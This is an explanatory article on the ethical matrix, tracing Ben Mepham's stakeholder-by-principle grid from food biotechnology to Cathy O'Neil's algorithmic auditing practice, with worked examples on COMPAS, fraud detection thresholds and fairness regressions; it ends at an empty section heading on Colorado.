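# The ethical matrix in algorithmic auditing and AI impact assessment

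## What an ethical matrix is and why algorithm auditors adopted it

An ethical matrix is a table for working out whom a technology affects and how. The rows are groups with a stake in the technology, the columns are ethical principles or concerns, and each cell contains a short statement of how that principle or concern applies to that group. The British bioethicist Ben Mepham introduced the method in 1994 to judge new biotechnologies in food and farming. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who audits algorithms, later adapted it for software that scores job applicants, borrowers and criminal defendants.

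Algorithmic audits and AI impact assessments now both use the ethical matrix. In an algorithmic audit, someone inside or outside the organisation that runs a system examines it against stated concerns or standards. An AI impact assessment is a structured forecast of a system's effects on people, which the developer or deployer usually writes before release. Both need an early list of who could be harmed and how, and people borrowed the matrix to produce that list.

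### Mepham's grid for food biotechnology

Mepham, who worked at the University of Nottingham's Centre for Applied Bioethics, started from medical ethics. The American bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress had proposed four principles for medicine: do no harm, do good, respect the patient's autonomy, and treat patients justly. Mepham (2000), in *The role of food ethics in food policy*, argued that food needs a different arrangement because its production, distribution and consumption affect so many parties. A doctor answers mainly to a patient, but a new way of producing milk affects farmers, shoppers, cows and the countryside, and respect for autonomy cannot mean the same thing for a shopper as for a cow.

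Mepham therefore merged the principles about harm and benefit into one, wellbeing, and kept autonomy and justice. This simplified the table, and he thought the two principles were hard to separate where people keep animals. The ethicists Schroeder and Palmer attribute the change to the different constituency that food ethics deals with. Mepham headed the last column "justice" in 2000 but was calling it "fairness" by 2006.

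Each column represents a tradition in moral philosophy. Wellbeing comes from utilitarianism, which judges actions by their outcomes. Autonomy comes from Immanuel Kant's demand that we treat others as ends in themselves and never merely as means. Fairness comes from John Rawls, who called justice the first virtue of social institutions. Mepham admitted that such a quick pairing risks caricature, but he kept all three because most people care about all three. The Food Ethics Council's *Ethical Matrix* (2019) similarly argues that hardly anyone could live as a consistent utilitarian or Kantian, and that people blend the theories with intuition and upbringing.

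His standard example is bovine somatotrophin, a genetically engineered hormone that farmers inject into cows to raise milk yields by roughly 10 to 15 per cent. *Ethical Matrix Manual* (Mepham, Kaiser and colleagues, 2006) gives the grid below for the hormone, where "biota" means wild plants and animals.

| | Wellbeing | Autonomy | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dairy farmers | Satisfactory income and working conditions | Freedom to manage the farm | Fair trade laws and practices |
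| Consumers | Safe and acceptable food; quality of life | Democratic, informed choice | Affordable food |
| Dairy cows | Animal welfare | Freedom to behave normally | Intrinsic value |
| Biota | Conservation | Biodiversity | Sustainability |

To get its own row, a group must matter in its own right, and the technology must affect it in a systematically different way from the other groups. Every dairy farmer is also a consumer, but the hormone affects people differently as farmers and as milk drinkers, so farmers and consumers get separate rows.

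The entries above are requirements, and the analyst next collects evidence on whether the technology meets them. For the welfare of cows, Mepham drew mainly on a 1999 European Commission report, and most of what he found counted against the hormone. Studies found that mastitis, a painful inflammation of the udder, rose by 15 to 79 per cent, and some found that pregnancy rates among cows that had calved once fell from 90 to 63 per cent. In the hormone's favour, he entered the claim that farmers with smaller herds could give each cow more attention.

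For farmers' wellbeing the evidence was about money. American government forecasts from 1994 had farmers who adopted the hormone gaining $3 per cow in 1999 and farmers who refused it losing $84. Both figures sit in one cell, though they describe people whose interests conflict, and a reader who saw only the row heading would never guess it. (O'Neil's later version deals with this by giving a subgroup its own row whenever its concerns differ.)

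Mepham judged consumers' autonomy by labelling. American milk from treated cows carried no label, and farmers who avoided the hormone could advertise this only at their own expense. He judged fairness to consumers by price, and left that cell neutral because he found no clear sign that the hormone had made milk cheaper.

### Why nobody can add up the cells

Mepham did not mean the grid to yield a verdict. He treated the principles as prima facie duties, which hold unless a stronger duty overrides them in a particular case, and people disagree about which duty is stronger. Some users score each cell from −2 (the technology strongly infringes the principle) to +2 (it strongly respects it). Mepham and his co-authors allowed this as shorthand but called adding the scores together "a serious misuse" of the method. The numbers are crude, and a −1 for animal welfare need not weigh the same as a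 −1 for farm profits. Even within one cell, harm and benefit may not cancel, since many people think the duty not to injure an animal is stronger than the duty to benefit it.

Another problem is that a matrix usually compares a proposed technology with the status quo. If the status quo is bad, the technology can look good by comparison and still be worse than an alternative that nobody considered.

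The same grid can support opposite decisions about the hormone. The United States licensed it for commercial use in 1994, and the European Union extended its moratorium indefinitely in 1999. Neither government explained its decision in ethical terms, but Mepham and his co-authors could reconstruct a respectable ethical case for each from the same twelve cells. A defender of the American decision would stress farmers' freedom to innovate and the economic gains, and would regard the extra disease in cows as treatable. A defender of the European decision would point to animal pain, unlabelled milk and unresolved questions about human health.

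The completed matrix shows where people disagree. Two people who differ over the hormone can find out whether they disagree about the facts in a cell or about how much that cell should count, and a committee has to put its reasons on the record. This is useful, but it depends heavily on who takes part. Mepham warned that people with commercial or ideological interests could exploit the framework. He wanted judges with no stake in the outcome to use it, though he conceded that such committees are hard to assemble.

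The manual describes two ways of running a workshop. Organisers can define the rows and cells beforehand, which keeps the discussion focused but can look undemocratic, or participants can define them, which takes longer and leaves more room for misunderstanding. At a 1999 workshop in Norway on the future of the fishing industry, researchers let stakeholders reshape the grid, which ended up with seven rows, including one for future generations, and with "dignity" in place of autonomy. The manual advises three months' preparation for a meeting of a day or two. Former participants praised the structure the grid gave to debate, but complained that loud voices could dominate, that issues of unequal importance got equal time, and that it was unclear how to get from the discussion to a decision.

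### What a single figure hides

Algorithm auditors adopted the matrix because the usual measures of whether a system works leave out the people it affects. In *Dealing with High Impact AI*, a statement to a United States Senate forum, O'Neil (2023) observed that those who deploy a system often prioritize accuracy, efficiency and profit, which may not address the concerns of someone applying for a job or insurance. She starts her audits by asking for whom the system could fail.

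The answer often depends on the kind of mistake. A false positive is a case the system wrongly flags, such as a defendant it rates as high-risk but whom the police never arrest again. A false negative is a case it wrongly lets pass. The same system makes both kinds of mistake, and they usually affect different people.

Northpointe sold American courts a tool called COMPAS, which scores defendants on their likelihood of rearrest within two years. DataIQ's *Assess biased algorithms with an ethical matrix*, a report of a talk by O'Neil, describes an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica of about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. ProPublica found that the tool wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk twice as often as white defendants, and wrongly rated white defendants as low-risk twice as often as black defendants. Northpointe replied that its tool was fair by another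 definition, predictive parity, which requires high-risk ratings to be correct equally often in every group.

Both sides could have been correct, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a tool rates 100 people in each of two groups, and the police later rearrest 50 people in group A and 20 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People rearrested | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| People rated high-risk | 50 | 20 |
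| High-risk ratings that prove right | 35 (70%) | 14 (70%) |
| False positives | 15 | 6 |
| False positives as a share of people not rearrested | 15 of 50 (30%) | 6 of 80 (7.5%) |

The tool is right about 158 of 200 people, an accuracy of 79 per cent. It also passes Northpointe's test, because 70 per cent of its high-risk ratings are correct in each group. But neither figure shows that people in group A who are never rearrested are four times as likely to be rated high-risk as people in group B who are never rearrested.

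O'Neil drew one matrix for each side of the COMPAS dispute. For ProPublica's argument, the rows were the court system, black defendants and white defendants, and she coloured the cell for black defendants and false positives red to mark a possible civil rights violation. The matrix shows the rate of wrongful high-risk ratings next to the group that bears it, so anyone who prefers another definition of fairness has to defend that preference openly. The colouring does not prove that ProPublica was right.

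She made the same argument about a child-abuse hotline in Pennsylvania, where an algorithm helped decide which reports warranted a family visit. A false positive there can put a child from a safe home into foster care, and a false negative can leave a child with an abuser. (DataIQ's write-up swaps the two labels.) O'Neil argued that anyone who uses such a system has already chosen a balance between these errors and should admit it, though she did not claim to know the right balance.

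### Harms without a legal standard

An auditor needs a standard to judge whether a system fails. Financial auditors have accounting rules, but there was no equivalent for many algorithmic harms. In a post for the software company Dataiku, O'Neil gave the example that what would count as racism in a crime risk score was still an open question. Researchers had not agreed on a substitute either. In her Senate statement, O'Neil described their debates about fairness as technical arguments over dozens of competing metrics.

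Legislators have since slowly filled some of the gap. Colorado passed a law against unfair discrimination by insurers' algorithms in 2021, but its insurance regulator was still drafting the statistical tests in late 2023. O'Neil hoped regulators would use the matrix for this work, to spell out how to comply with an existing law when an algorithm makes the decision.

A fixed checklist would not have worked in the meantime, because the failures she had collected had so little in common. One came from bad statistics, another from missing data, and another from a hiring filter that contained an illegal mental health examination, and each harmed different people. She argued that a matrix might have led IBM, Microsoft and Amazon to discover before release that their facial recognition worked worse on women and on people of colour, a flaw that outside researchers found instead. That is plausible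 but conjectural, because even with a row for dark-skinned women to prompt the question, someone would still have had to run the test.

### From food ethics to algorithms

In 2016 O'Neil published *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a book about opaque scoring systems and the damage they do, and founded O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), which has since worked for regulators, enforcement agencies and private companies. She and the philosopher Hanna Gunn set out the adapted matrix in *Near-Term Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Matrix*, a chapter of *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, edited by S. Matthew Liao. O'Neil and Gunn (2020) dealt with systems already used in advertising, credit rating and sentencing. They argued that the people who develop and deploy such systems bear a particular responsibility for the moral consequences, and they offered the matrix to help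 with the reflection that responsibility requires.

Much of Liao's volume grew out of a 2016 conference at New York University. In his review of the book, *Social and Political Aspects of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Symons (2025) complained that its part on near-term AI had no papers on privacy, bias, fairness or explainability. He thought O'Neil and Gunn came closest, but he read their chapter mainly as an argument for a methodological tool, so evidence that the tool works has to come from other sources.

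The adaptation kept the grid but changed most of what goes into it. *Auditing Algorithmic Risk*, ORCAA's own account in MIT Sloan Management Review, credits Mepham but describes his purpose as running ethical experiments, which poorly fits his own description. Stakeholders replaced Mepham's interest groups and include any person, group or organisation that a system affects, among them its builders, its users and people who never use it. Concerns replaced his three principles and cover the ways the system could fail or benefit a stakeholder, in that stakeholder's own terms. Mepham assessed a technology, such as a milk hormone, whereas ORCAA assesses a use case, which is a system together with its purpose, its users and the people it is used on. The same résumé-scoring software would therefore need one matrix for hiring loggers and another for hiring professors.

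*A Methodology for Ethics-by-Design AI Systems* (Muhlenbach, 2020) stayed closer to Mepham's matrix than ORCAA did, keeping values as the columns. Its grid for a music recommender had rows for listeners, artists, the streaming service and independent labels, and columns for culture, equity, diversity, trust and usefulness. Fixed values guarantee that somebody considers equity even if no participant raises it. ORCAA's open columns let people name harms that no list of principles would bring to mind, but if an affected group is absent, its concerns may never be raised. O'Neil saw this danger and said that the matrix had to serve people who were not part of the discussion.

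She also agreed with Mepham about the value of the result. She called the matrix an imperfect tool that relies on subjective judgements in each cell and is not "algorithmic itself". Its purpose, she said, is to make sure that nobody has ignored an obvious problem.

Even that modest claim needs testing. Tests should show what the grid captures when real people fill it in and which harms they miss. They should also show whether the findings change designs, since the auditors in an audit like ORCAA's only raise alerts and leave it to others to fix the problem or withdraw the system. A matrix that starts from one use case also may not work for a general-purpose model, because such a model can perform many different tasks and companies build it into many products.

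## How the matrix is built for a single algorithm

ORCAA builds each matrix for one use case, so the auditor first has to define it. According to O'Neil's Senate statement, this means establishing where, when and how people use the system, who uses it on whom, and what they decide with it. The answers limit the scope of the audit and largely determine who appears in the rows.

*Auditing as policy* (O'Neil, 2023), a note for an OECD competition committee, describes a score that predicts type 2 diabetes. A doctor can use the score to keep a patient healthy, and an employer can use it as a pretext for not hiring someone. The software may be identical, but job applicants belong only in the matrix for the employer's use, and they have reason to fear the score even when it is accurate.

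### Finding the rows

Next, the auditor lists everyone the system affects and splits any group whose members have distinct concerns. In her Dataiku post, O'Neil began with a single row for job candidates and then gave separate rows to veterans, people with disabilities, and older candidates, who worry about ageism. The split depends on what the system might do to people, so candidates with brown eyes get no row unless eye colour changes how the system treats them.

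Sometimes a law supplies the headings. Colorado's 2021 law on insurers' algorithms named the protected characteristics, such as race, religion, sex and disability. When ORCAA helped the state's insurance regulator carry out the law, the matrix had a row for every group within each characteristic and a column for each stage at which an insurer could treat customers unfairly, from marketing and pricing to handling claims. The grid was very large, and the regulator chose to start with the part covering whether life insurers offered cover to people of different races and ethnicities, and at what price.

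### From interviews to colours

The columns usually come from interviews. ORCAA describes the system to representatives of each group as simply as it can, then asks how the system could fail for them, how that would hurt them, and how the system could succeed for them. The benefits matter when a new system replaces an old one, because somebody has to check that the new one works at least as well. Each answer becomes a column, so the auditor checks a concern raised by one group for every group.

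Choosing the representatives is a large part of the work. O'Neil advised competition authorities to have an ethical review board that includes many stakeholders draw up the first list of groups and possible failures. ORCAA concedes in MIT Sloan Management Review that nobody can find a representative for every perspective.

The auditor then judges how severe each concern is for each group. ORCAA considers how likely the harm is, how many people it would reach and how badly it would hurt them, using any existing data. It gives no formula for combining the three, so one auditor could rate a rare catastrophe and a common nuisance as equally severe while another rates them very differently. O'Neil also told the Senate forum that auditors often cannot tell at first whether a harm is happening at all, so some colours are guesses until the harm is measured.

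ORCAA colours a cell red if the stakeholder could suffer grave harm or if the algorithm breaks a hard constraint, such as a law against discrimination. It calls these cells "existential risks", meaning a grave threat to one stakeholder, not to humanity. Yellow means there is some ethical worry, and green means the system meets the stakeholder's aims and raises no worries. An earlier scheme, which DataIQ reported from O'Neil's talk, used amber for a neutral effect. Readers therefore need to know which scheme the auditor used before they interpret a yellow or amber cell.

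ORCAA's sketch for a chatbot called Tessa shows how the colours are used. The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, took Tessa off its website in 2023 after screenshots showed it giving harmful diet advice. ORCAA's rows were for visitors who chatted with Tessa, visitors with eating disorders, the charity, the company that built the chatbot, and practitioners who treat eating disorders. ORCAA coloured two cells red, one for the danger that toxic advice would harm visitors with eating disorders and one for the danger that the charity would lose its standing as a trusted organisation after a public failure. It coloured the same dangers yellow for the other groups concerned about them.

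ORCAA claims that an audit using its methods could have prevented the failure. The sketch is weak evidence for this, because ORCAA imagined the stakeholders' concerns without interviewing anyone and already knew what had gone wrong.

Once the cells are coloured, the auditor considers how to balance conflicting concerns across the whole grid. Usually this means choosing between kinds of error that hurt different people. *Algorithm Audits* (2025), slides for a committee of the California State Assembly, adds a last step in which auditors write statistical tests and a task list for the most serious risks.

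ORCAA recommends drafting the matrix while developers are still designing the system, or at the latest when an organisation starts using it. The matrix should then be revised whenever someone reports an indirect effect or a subgroup emerges with a new concern.

### A worked example: catching fraud

ORCAA illustrates the method with a payments company whose algorithm reviews every transaction for fraud. When the algorithm flags a transaction, the company blocks the payment and freezes the customer's account. ORCAA calls a false flag a major problem for customers and a moderate one for the company, which loses business and handles complaints. Undetected fraud harms the company, and honest customers are indifferent to it.

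ORCAA gives no figures for the example, so the numbers below are invented. Suppose the company handles 1,000,000 transactions a month, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. The algorithm gives each transaction a suspicion score and flags those above a threshold. The company is considering lowering the threshold, which would flag more transactions.

| | Current threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
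| Frauds caught | 800 | 900 |
| Frauds missed | 200 | 100 |
| Honest payments blocked | 4,995 (0.5%) | 9,990 (1%) |
| Share of flags that hit honest customers | 86% | 92% |
| Transactions judged correctly | 99.5% | 99.0% |

To choose between the thresholds, the company needs to compare the extra fraud caught with the extra legitimate payments blocked. The looser threshold catches 100 more frauds and blocks 4,995 more legitimate payments, or about 50 for each extra fraud. Accuracy doesn't help with this choice. Only one transaction in a thousand is fraudulent, so an algorithm that never flagged anything would be right 99.9 per cent of the time, more often than with either threshold, but would catch no fraud.

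The change saves the company $5,025 a month if each missed fraud costs it $300 and each false flag costs it $5 in lost business and complaints. Its monthly fraud losses fall from $60,000 to $30,000, while the cost of false flags rises from $24,975 to $49,950. The company would lose money on the change only if each false flag cost it more than about $6. This calculation leaves out the harm to customers whose accounts are frozen.

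Suppose the million transactions come from 50,000 customers who make 20 payments each. If false flags occur at random, the share of customers who lose access to their accounts at least once a month rises from 9.5 per cent to 18.2 per cent. Most of them have another card, so this is a nuisance. But 5,000 of the 50,000 customers have no other way to pay for food or rent. Their concern is different enough to justify a separate row, and the number of them locked out rises from about 477 to about 910.

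The colours also need cut-offs. Suppose everyone involved has agreed to colour the company's fraud losses yellow above $50,000 a month and green below that. They have also agreed that a frozen account is a grave harm to someone with no other way to pay, and that the cell for this group turns red once more than one in ten of its members have their accounts frozen.

| | Honest payment blocked, account frozen | Fraud goes undetected |
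|---|---|---|
| Company | Yellow, stays yellow | Yellow, turns green |
| Honest customers with another way to pay | Yellow, stays yellow | No concern |
| Honest customers with no other way to pay | Yellow, turns red | No concern |

The change turns one of the company's cells green and one cell red for the customers who can least afford it. Without the extra row, the auditor would have seen an improvement for the company and no change for customers.

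The colours are crude, though, so an auditor should keep the numbers next to them. The cell for customers with a second card stays yellow even though their freezes double. Customers with no other way to pay were already at 9.5 per cent, just under the agreed limit, and a slightly stricter limit would have made their cell red at both thresholds.

The grid may also lead someone to question the choice of thresholds. Most of the harm comes from the freeze, so the company could hold a suspicious payment and text the customer before freezing anything. That would probably help customers under either threshold, but a team only tuning the algorithm might never think of it.

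Even this small grid needs revising. ORCAA's assumption that customers are indifferent to undetected fraud holds only if the company refunds the victims quickly. If it does not, the victims need their own row, and their cell for undetected fraud would improve under the looser threshold. False flags may also cluster on people whose spending looks unusual, such as migrants who send money home, in which case the rate for them would be much higher than the average of 1 per cent.

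### Open concerns or fixed principles

With Mepham's columns, an auditor would have found the migrants' problem earlier. The auditor has to ask under fairness whether freezes affect some customers more than others, and under autonomy whether customers can find out why the company froze their accounts and contest the decision. Neither question appears in the two-column grid above, because nobody in the example raised it.

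Schroeder and Palmer (2003), in *Technology assessment and the 'ethical matrix'*, considered letting users fill an empty grid with their own rows and principles, but defended fixed columns because people forget things or deliberately leave them out. They used turkey farming to show what a principle can add. Breeders have selected turkeys so heavily that the birds can hardly mate naturally, and farmers rely on artificial insemination. An assessor who asked only about welfare might see nothing wrong with this, but would object if also required to consider the birds' bodily integrity.

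They also pointed to the Norwegian workshop on fisheries, where the organisers started from an empty grid and fish ended up without a row. This example is weaker than it looks, because the version of that grid in the manual by Mepham and colleagues has a row for the biosphere, and its first cell requires that fish and other animals suffer no unnecessary pain.

Fixed principles can also miss things. The Food Ethics Council accepts that wellbeing, autonomy and justice do not cover every legitimate ethical concern. A principle may also be too vague to settle anything. Schroeder and Palmer objected that "justice" can mean equal shares or shares according to merit, so people who agree on the word may want opposite policies. They proposed replacing it with solidarity, but that is hardly more precise. ORCAA's columns are more specific. "The company blocks an honest payment" means the same thing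 to everyone in the room, and someone can count how often it happens.

O'Neil's own columns mix different kinds of concern. For the COMPAS dispute, she used a type of error, the false positive, for ProPublica's side and technical definitions of fairness, including predictive parity, for Northpointe's. In *weapons of math destruction* (2020), a blog post about a talk she gave in Milwaukee, a listener recalled data quality, perceived fairness and transparency as things the matrix makes data scientists consider. Transparency is close to one of Mepham's principles, while data quality is a property of the system.

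This mixture causes two difficulties. First, the columns can overlap. Poor data is one cause of false positives, so an auditor who colours both cells red may have counted one problem twice. Second, few defendants would tell an interviewer that they worry about predictive parity. A column like that comes from a statistician, and in the COMPAS case it came from the vendor's defence of its product. If the columns are meant to record what stakeholders fear, technical definitions fit better in the later step where auditors decide what to measure.

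An auditor could combine the two approaches by taking the columns from interviews and then checking each row against Mepham's three principles for anything missing. In the fraud example, this check would have taken a few minutes and added at least two columns.

### Who decides between the cells

The main objection to the matrix is that it has no rule for weighing one cell against another. Schroeder and Palmer raised this objection to Mepham's original version. They followed the philosopher Kurt Baier, who thought that moral reasoning involves finding the relevant facts, weighing them and then deciding. They judged the matrix very good for finding facts but no help in weighing them, and they tried several ways to fix this.

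The simplest way to reach a decision from the matrix is to count the points for and against. On Schroeder and Palmer's list, the points against the milk hormone outnumber those in favour by three to one. Mepham's objection to adding up scores applies here too. Schroeder and Palmer added that totalling gains and losses is a consequentialist way to decide, whereas the matrix was supposed to give other moral traditions equal consideration.

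Counting colors doesn't work any better in the fraud example. If green scores 1, yellow 0 and red −1, the scores for each threshold add up to zero, so the change appears neutral, even though about 430 more people lose access to their only means of payment and the company saves $5,025.

Schroeder and Palmer next considered ranking the cells, for instance by placing human autonomy above human wellbeing, and human wellbeing above animal welfare. They thought that people would never agree on a ranking and that any ranking would again favour one moral tradition.

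Auditors use ORCAA's colours mainly to decide which risks to deal with first, although the colours look like a ranking of this kind. Where a law forbids an outcome, a red cell comes close to a veto. Elsewhere, the colours soon stop helping auditors choose between risks. For example, if undetected fraud threatened to bankrupt the payments company, the company's own cell would be red too, and it would have to choose between that cell and a red cell for its customers.

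Schroeder and Palmer concluded that the only workable answer was for informed stakeholders to discuss the matter and, if necessary, take a majority vote. In ORCAA's procedure, the people interviewed raise concerns, but the organisation's leaders decide what to do about them, within the law and their own internal rules. A vote would not necessarily protect the weakest group either, since in the fraud example customers with another way to pay outnumber those without one by nine to one.

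O'Neil's reply, which she made about the child-abuse hotline, is that whoever uses an algorithm has already chosen a balance between its errors. In the talk DataIQ reported, she said developers make this choice when they define success for an algorithm and pick the quantity it should maximise. A company that adopts the looser threshold has accepted about 50 blocked honest payments for each extra fraud it catches, even if nobody there has calculated the figure. With the matrix, someone has to review and approve that ratio, and the company can then monitor whether the algorithm keeps to it.

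The reply is consistent with the responsibility that O'Neil and Gunn assign to developers and deployers. If a formula calculated the right threshold, the company could more easily avoid that responsibility by blaming the formula.

This is a good reason not to want a formula, but it doesn't guarantee a good decision. The people accountable for the decision often profit from it. O'Neil told her audience that "the matrix is what shows you who is in power". In the fraud example that is the company, which gets the green cell and makes the decision. It can see the red cell and adopt the looser threshold anyway. The matrix will put pressure on the company only if a regulator, an independent board or the customers get to see it.

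Mepham and colleagues report that some users of the original matrix decide how much each cell matters before they look at any effects, while others wait for the evidence. Their manual allows either. When the decision-maker has money at stake, deciding early seems safer. If the payments company commits to the limit of one in ten before anyone calculates the results, it cannot easily raise the limit to one in five afterwards to turn the red cell yellow again.

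## From a worrying cell to a test and a threshold

The payments company could set a limit for its red cell because it could count frozen accounts. Unequal treatment is harder to measure. Women applying for a job may worry that a résumé-scoring tool marks them down for being women. A lower average score for women does not prove this, because the men who applied may have had more experience.

ORCAA measures unequal treatment with a procedure called Explainable Fairness, which O'Neil, Sargeant and Appel set out in *Explainable Fairness in Regulatory Algorithmic Auditing* (2024). The auditor compares outcomes between groups after controlling for legitimate factors, characteristics that may fairly explain a difference in that setting. If a large gap remains, someone has to address it. Most of the difficulty lies in deciding which factors are legitimate and how big a gap has to be to count as large.

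### Choosing the outcome and the groups

The auditor first turns the concern into a measurable outcome. In hiring, the obvious outcome is a job offer, but ORCAA's website also lists rejection at the résumé stage, an invitation to interview, and who applies. The choice matters because an employer that compares offers only among the people it interviewed will miss a tool that stops women from getting interviews.

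Price seems the natural outcome for car insurance, but a group that has more accidents will pay more even if the insurer treats everyone alike. O'Neil (2022), in *Explainable Fairness*, a set of slides, proposed the loss ratio instead. A premium covers losses, expenses and profit, so:

loss ratio = losses ÷ premium = 1 − (expenses ÷ premium) − (profit ÷ premium)

Suppose drivers in one group pay $1,000 a year on average and cost the insurer $700 in claims, while drivers in another pay $1,500 and cost $1,050. The second group pays 50 per cent more, but both loss ratios are 70 per cent. If the second group's claims came to only $900, its ratio would be 60 per cent, and the insurer would be keeping an extra ten cents of every dollar for expenses or profit. O'Neil thought an insurer might justify higher expenses for one race than another, but probably not higher profits.

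The auditor also needs to know who belongs to which group, but companies often have no record of their customers' race, so auditors estimate it from names and addresses. O'Neil conceded that no method for this is perfect. When the errors are random, they usually make the measured gap between groups smaller than the real one, because each estimated group includes some members of the other.

The simplest comparison is the adverse impact ratio:

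adverse impact ratio = lowest group's pass rate ÷ highest group's pass rate

If 70 per cent of women and 75 per cent of men pass a screening test, the ratio of the two pass rates is 0.70 ÷ 0.75 = 0.93. Under the four-fifths rule used in American hiring, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign, so this test would not be flagged.

The ratio is easy to calculate, but it can mislead. If 98 per cent of one group pass and 96 per cent of another, the ratio is 0.98, which looks acceptable, but members of the second group are twice as likely to fail. The ratio also does not reflect the number of people. If four of five men and three of five women pass, the ratio is 0.75, but if one more woman passed, it would be 1.

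### Adding a control

The adverse impact ratio compares everyone in one group with everyone in another. To compare similar people, the auditor uses regression, a statistical method that estimates how an outcome varies with several characteristics at once. With one legitimate factor, the equation is:

outcome = c + β₁ × group + β₂ × factor + error

Here "group" is 1 for members of the group that may be worse off and 0 for everyone else, and c is a constant. The auditor first runs the regression without the factor, so β₁ is the gap between the two groups' averages. The auditor then adds the factor, and β₁ becomes the gap between members of the two groups who have the same value of that factor.

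The figures below are for an imaginary mortgage lender with 1,000 applicants from each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with high credit scores | 800 | 400 |
| Of these, approved | 720 (90%) | 352 (88%) |
| Applicants with low credit scores | 200 | 600 |
| Of these, approved | 100 (50%) | 288 (48%) |
| All applicants approved | 820 (82%) | 640 (64%) |

Without a control, the regression gives:

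approval rate = 0.82 − 0.18 × group B

With credit scores as a control, it gives:

approval rate = 0.50 − 0.02 × group B + 0.40 × high score

Controlling for score shrinks the approval gap from 18 percentage points to 2. A high score adds 40 points to an applicant's chance of approval, and the share of applicants with high scores is 40 points larger in group A. Multiplying the two gives the 16-point reduction.

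The adverse impact ratio changes in the same way. Across all applicants it is 0.64 ÷ 0.82 = 0.78, which fails the four-fifths rule. It is 0.98 among applicants with high credit scores and 0.96 among those with low scores, both of which pass. The lender's decisions are the same in both calculations, so whether the lender passes depends on whether credit scores are a legitimate factor.

### Can a credit score excuse a gap?

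American mortgage lenders face this question. White and Asian applicants have higher average FICO scores, the most familiar credit scores in America, than black and Hispanic applicants, whom lenders reject more often. MIT Sloan Management Review describes a Federal Reserve Board analysis of these rejections that controlled for the applicant's FICO score, the size of the loan, the ratio of the applicant's debts to income, and the ratio of the loan to the property's value. The researchers thereby treated all four factors as legitimate, but ORCAA complains that nobody explicitly discussed why.

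A lender would say that a credit score measures how likely someone is to repay, which a lender ought to care about. The objection is that the score carries past discrimination into the present. FICO scores favour homeowners because mortgage payments have long counted towards them, while rent payments have counted only since 2014, and only in some versions. Redlining, American lenders' decades-long practice of refusing mortgages in black neighbourhoods, helped create today's racial gap in home ownership.

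The imaginary lender shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 200 of the 600 low scorers in group B have always paid their rent on time and would have high scores if rent counted, while nobody in group A would change category. Group B would then have 600 high scorers. The lender approved 352 of the original 400 and 96 (48 per cent) of the other 200, for a total of 448, or 75 per cent. It approved 90 per cent of the high scorers in group A. Correcting the score used as a control therefore widens the gap between the groups' high scorers from 2 percentage points to 15. The original control had hidden most of the unfairness by treating reliable renters as bad risks.

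A lender could reply that it didn't design the score or cause the redlining, and that a low score may still predict missed payments. The two sides disagree about whether a legitimate factor only has to predict repayment, which would allow the credit score, or must also be free of past discrimination. The stricter standard would rule out the credit score, but it might also rule out income and savings, leaving the lender with few factors to use. ORCAA leaves this dispute open, calling it a matter of ethics and policy that no calculation can settle.

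O'Neil's slides did propose a calculation to help with such disputes, using car insurance. Suppose an insurer wants to count a customer's credit-based score as a legitimate factor. The regulator would calculate:

balance = r² of the credit score predicting the loss ratio ÷ r² of race predicting the credit score

r² is the share of the variation in one variable that another accounts for. If credit scores account for 6 per cent of the variation in loss ratios, and race accounts for 3 per cent of the variation in credit scores, the balance is 6 divided by 3, or 2. The insurer could use the factor if the balance was high enough and race did not predict the factor too well. O'Neil left the cut-offs blank for regulators to fill in.

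She also proposed a cap on how well all the legitimate factors together could predict race. In the *Algorithm Audits* flowchart, each time the auditor finds a big gap, the parties negotiate over a possible explanation, and if they accept it, the auditor measures the gap again. Without a cap, a company could keep proposing factors until the gap disappeared.

A more serious flaw in the balance is that overcharging people with poor credit makes credit scores look more legitimate. The insurer's extra profit from these customers lowers their loss ratio, so credit scores then predict the loss ratio well. In a comment on the slides, Jacob Appel, ORCAA's chief strategist, suggested admitting only factors with a clear causal link to the insurer's expenses. He expected insurers to insist on controlling for a car's value, because some of their costs are the same for cheap and expensive cars, and he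 thought the regulator would have to agree even if value was highly correlated with race. His rule would exclude the overcharging, but he added that ORCAA still had to work out the details.

### Dials and red lines

Once the parties agree on the factors, they need to set a limit on the gap that remains. In her Senate statement, O'Neil gave a hypothetical example in which student loan interest rates are fair if the average differs by less than one percentage point between racial groups, after accounting for borrowers' FICO scores. A borrower can understand this rule and object to any part of it, including the use of FICO scores.

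A limit can be fixed, like the four-fifths rule, or relative, like ORCAA's example of a rule that any company whose gender pay gap exceeds the industry average must reduce it. A relative limit like this tightens as the industry improves, but if every company gets worse together, a company with an average gap still passes. O'Neil hoped that a regulator using one test for a whole industry could identify the stragglers and raise the standard over time.

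She compares monitoring an algorithm to flying a plane. Engineers test a plane before it leaves the factory and inspect it before each flight, but it still needs a cockpit because conditions change in the air. An algorithm's cockpit has a dial for each major way it could fail, with a red line at the limit. The payments company would have a dial for customers with no other way to pay, showing the share whose accounts it froze that month, with a red line at 10 per cent.

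*Algorithm Audits* distinguishes between warning and intervening, and the company would have to decide in advance which to do at the red line. It might warn a manager, who looks into the freezes, or stop the algorithm from freezing accounts until someone has reviewed it. Someone needs the authority to do one or the other, because otherwise the dial would record the harm without leading to any action.

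The slides use the Justice Department's settlement with Meta, the owner of Facebook, as a case study. The department had sued, alleging that Meta's algorithms used protected characteristics to decide who saw housing advertisements. Under the settlement, Meta has to compare the race and gender of the people eligible to see an advertisement with those of the people who actually see it. It measures the difference using the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the smallest share of one audience that would have to change group for the two to match. If women are 50 per cent of the eligible audience and 42 per cent of the actual audience, the distance is 8 percentage points. The targets for this distance tighten over time, and an independent monitor checks whether Meta meets them.

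The monitor provides an outside check, which the cockpit comparison leaves out. A pilot who ignores a red line will probably crash with the passengers, but a company that ignores one may lose nothing. O'Neil does say that outside auditors should test the cockpit. But ORCAA also sells cockpit design as a service, including help choosing the thresholds, so a client that wants an independent check would have to hire someone else.

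### Colorado tries to write the test

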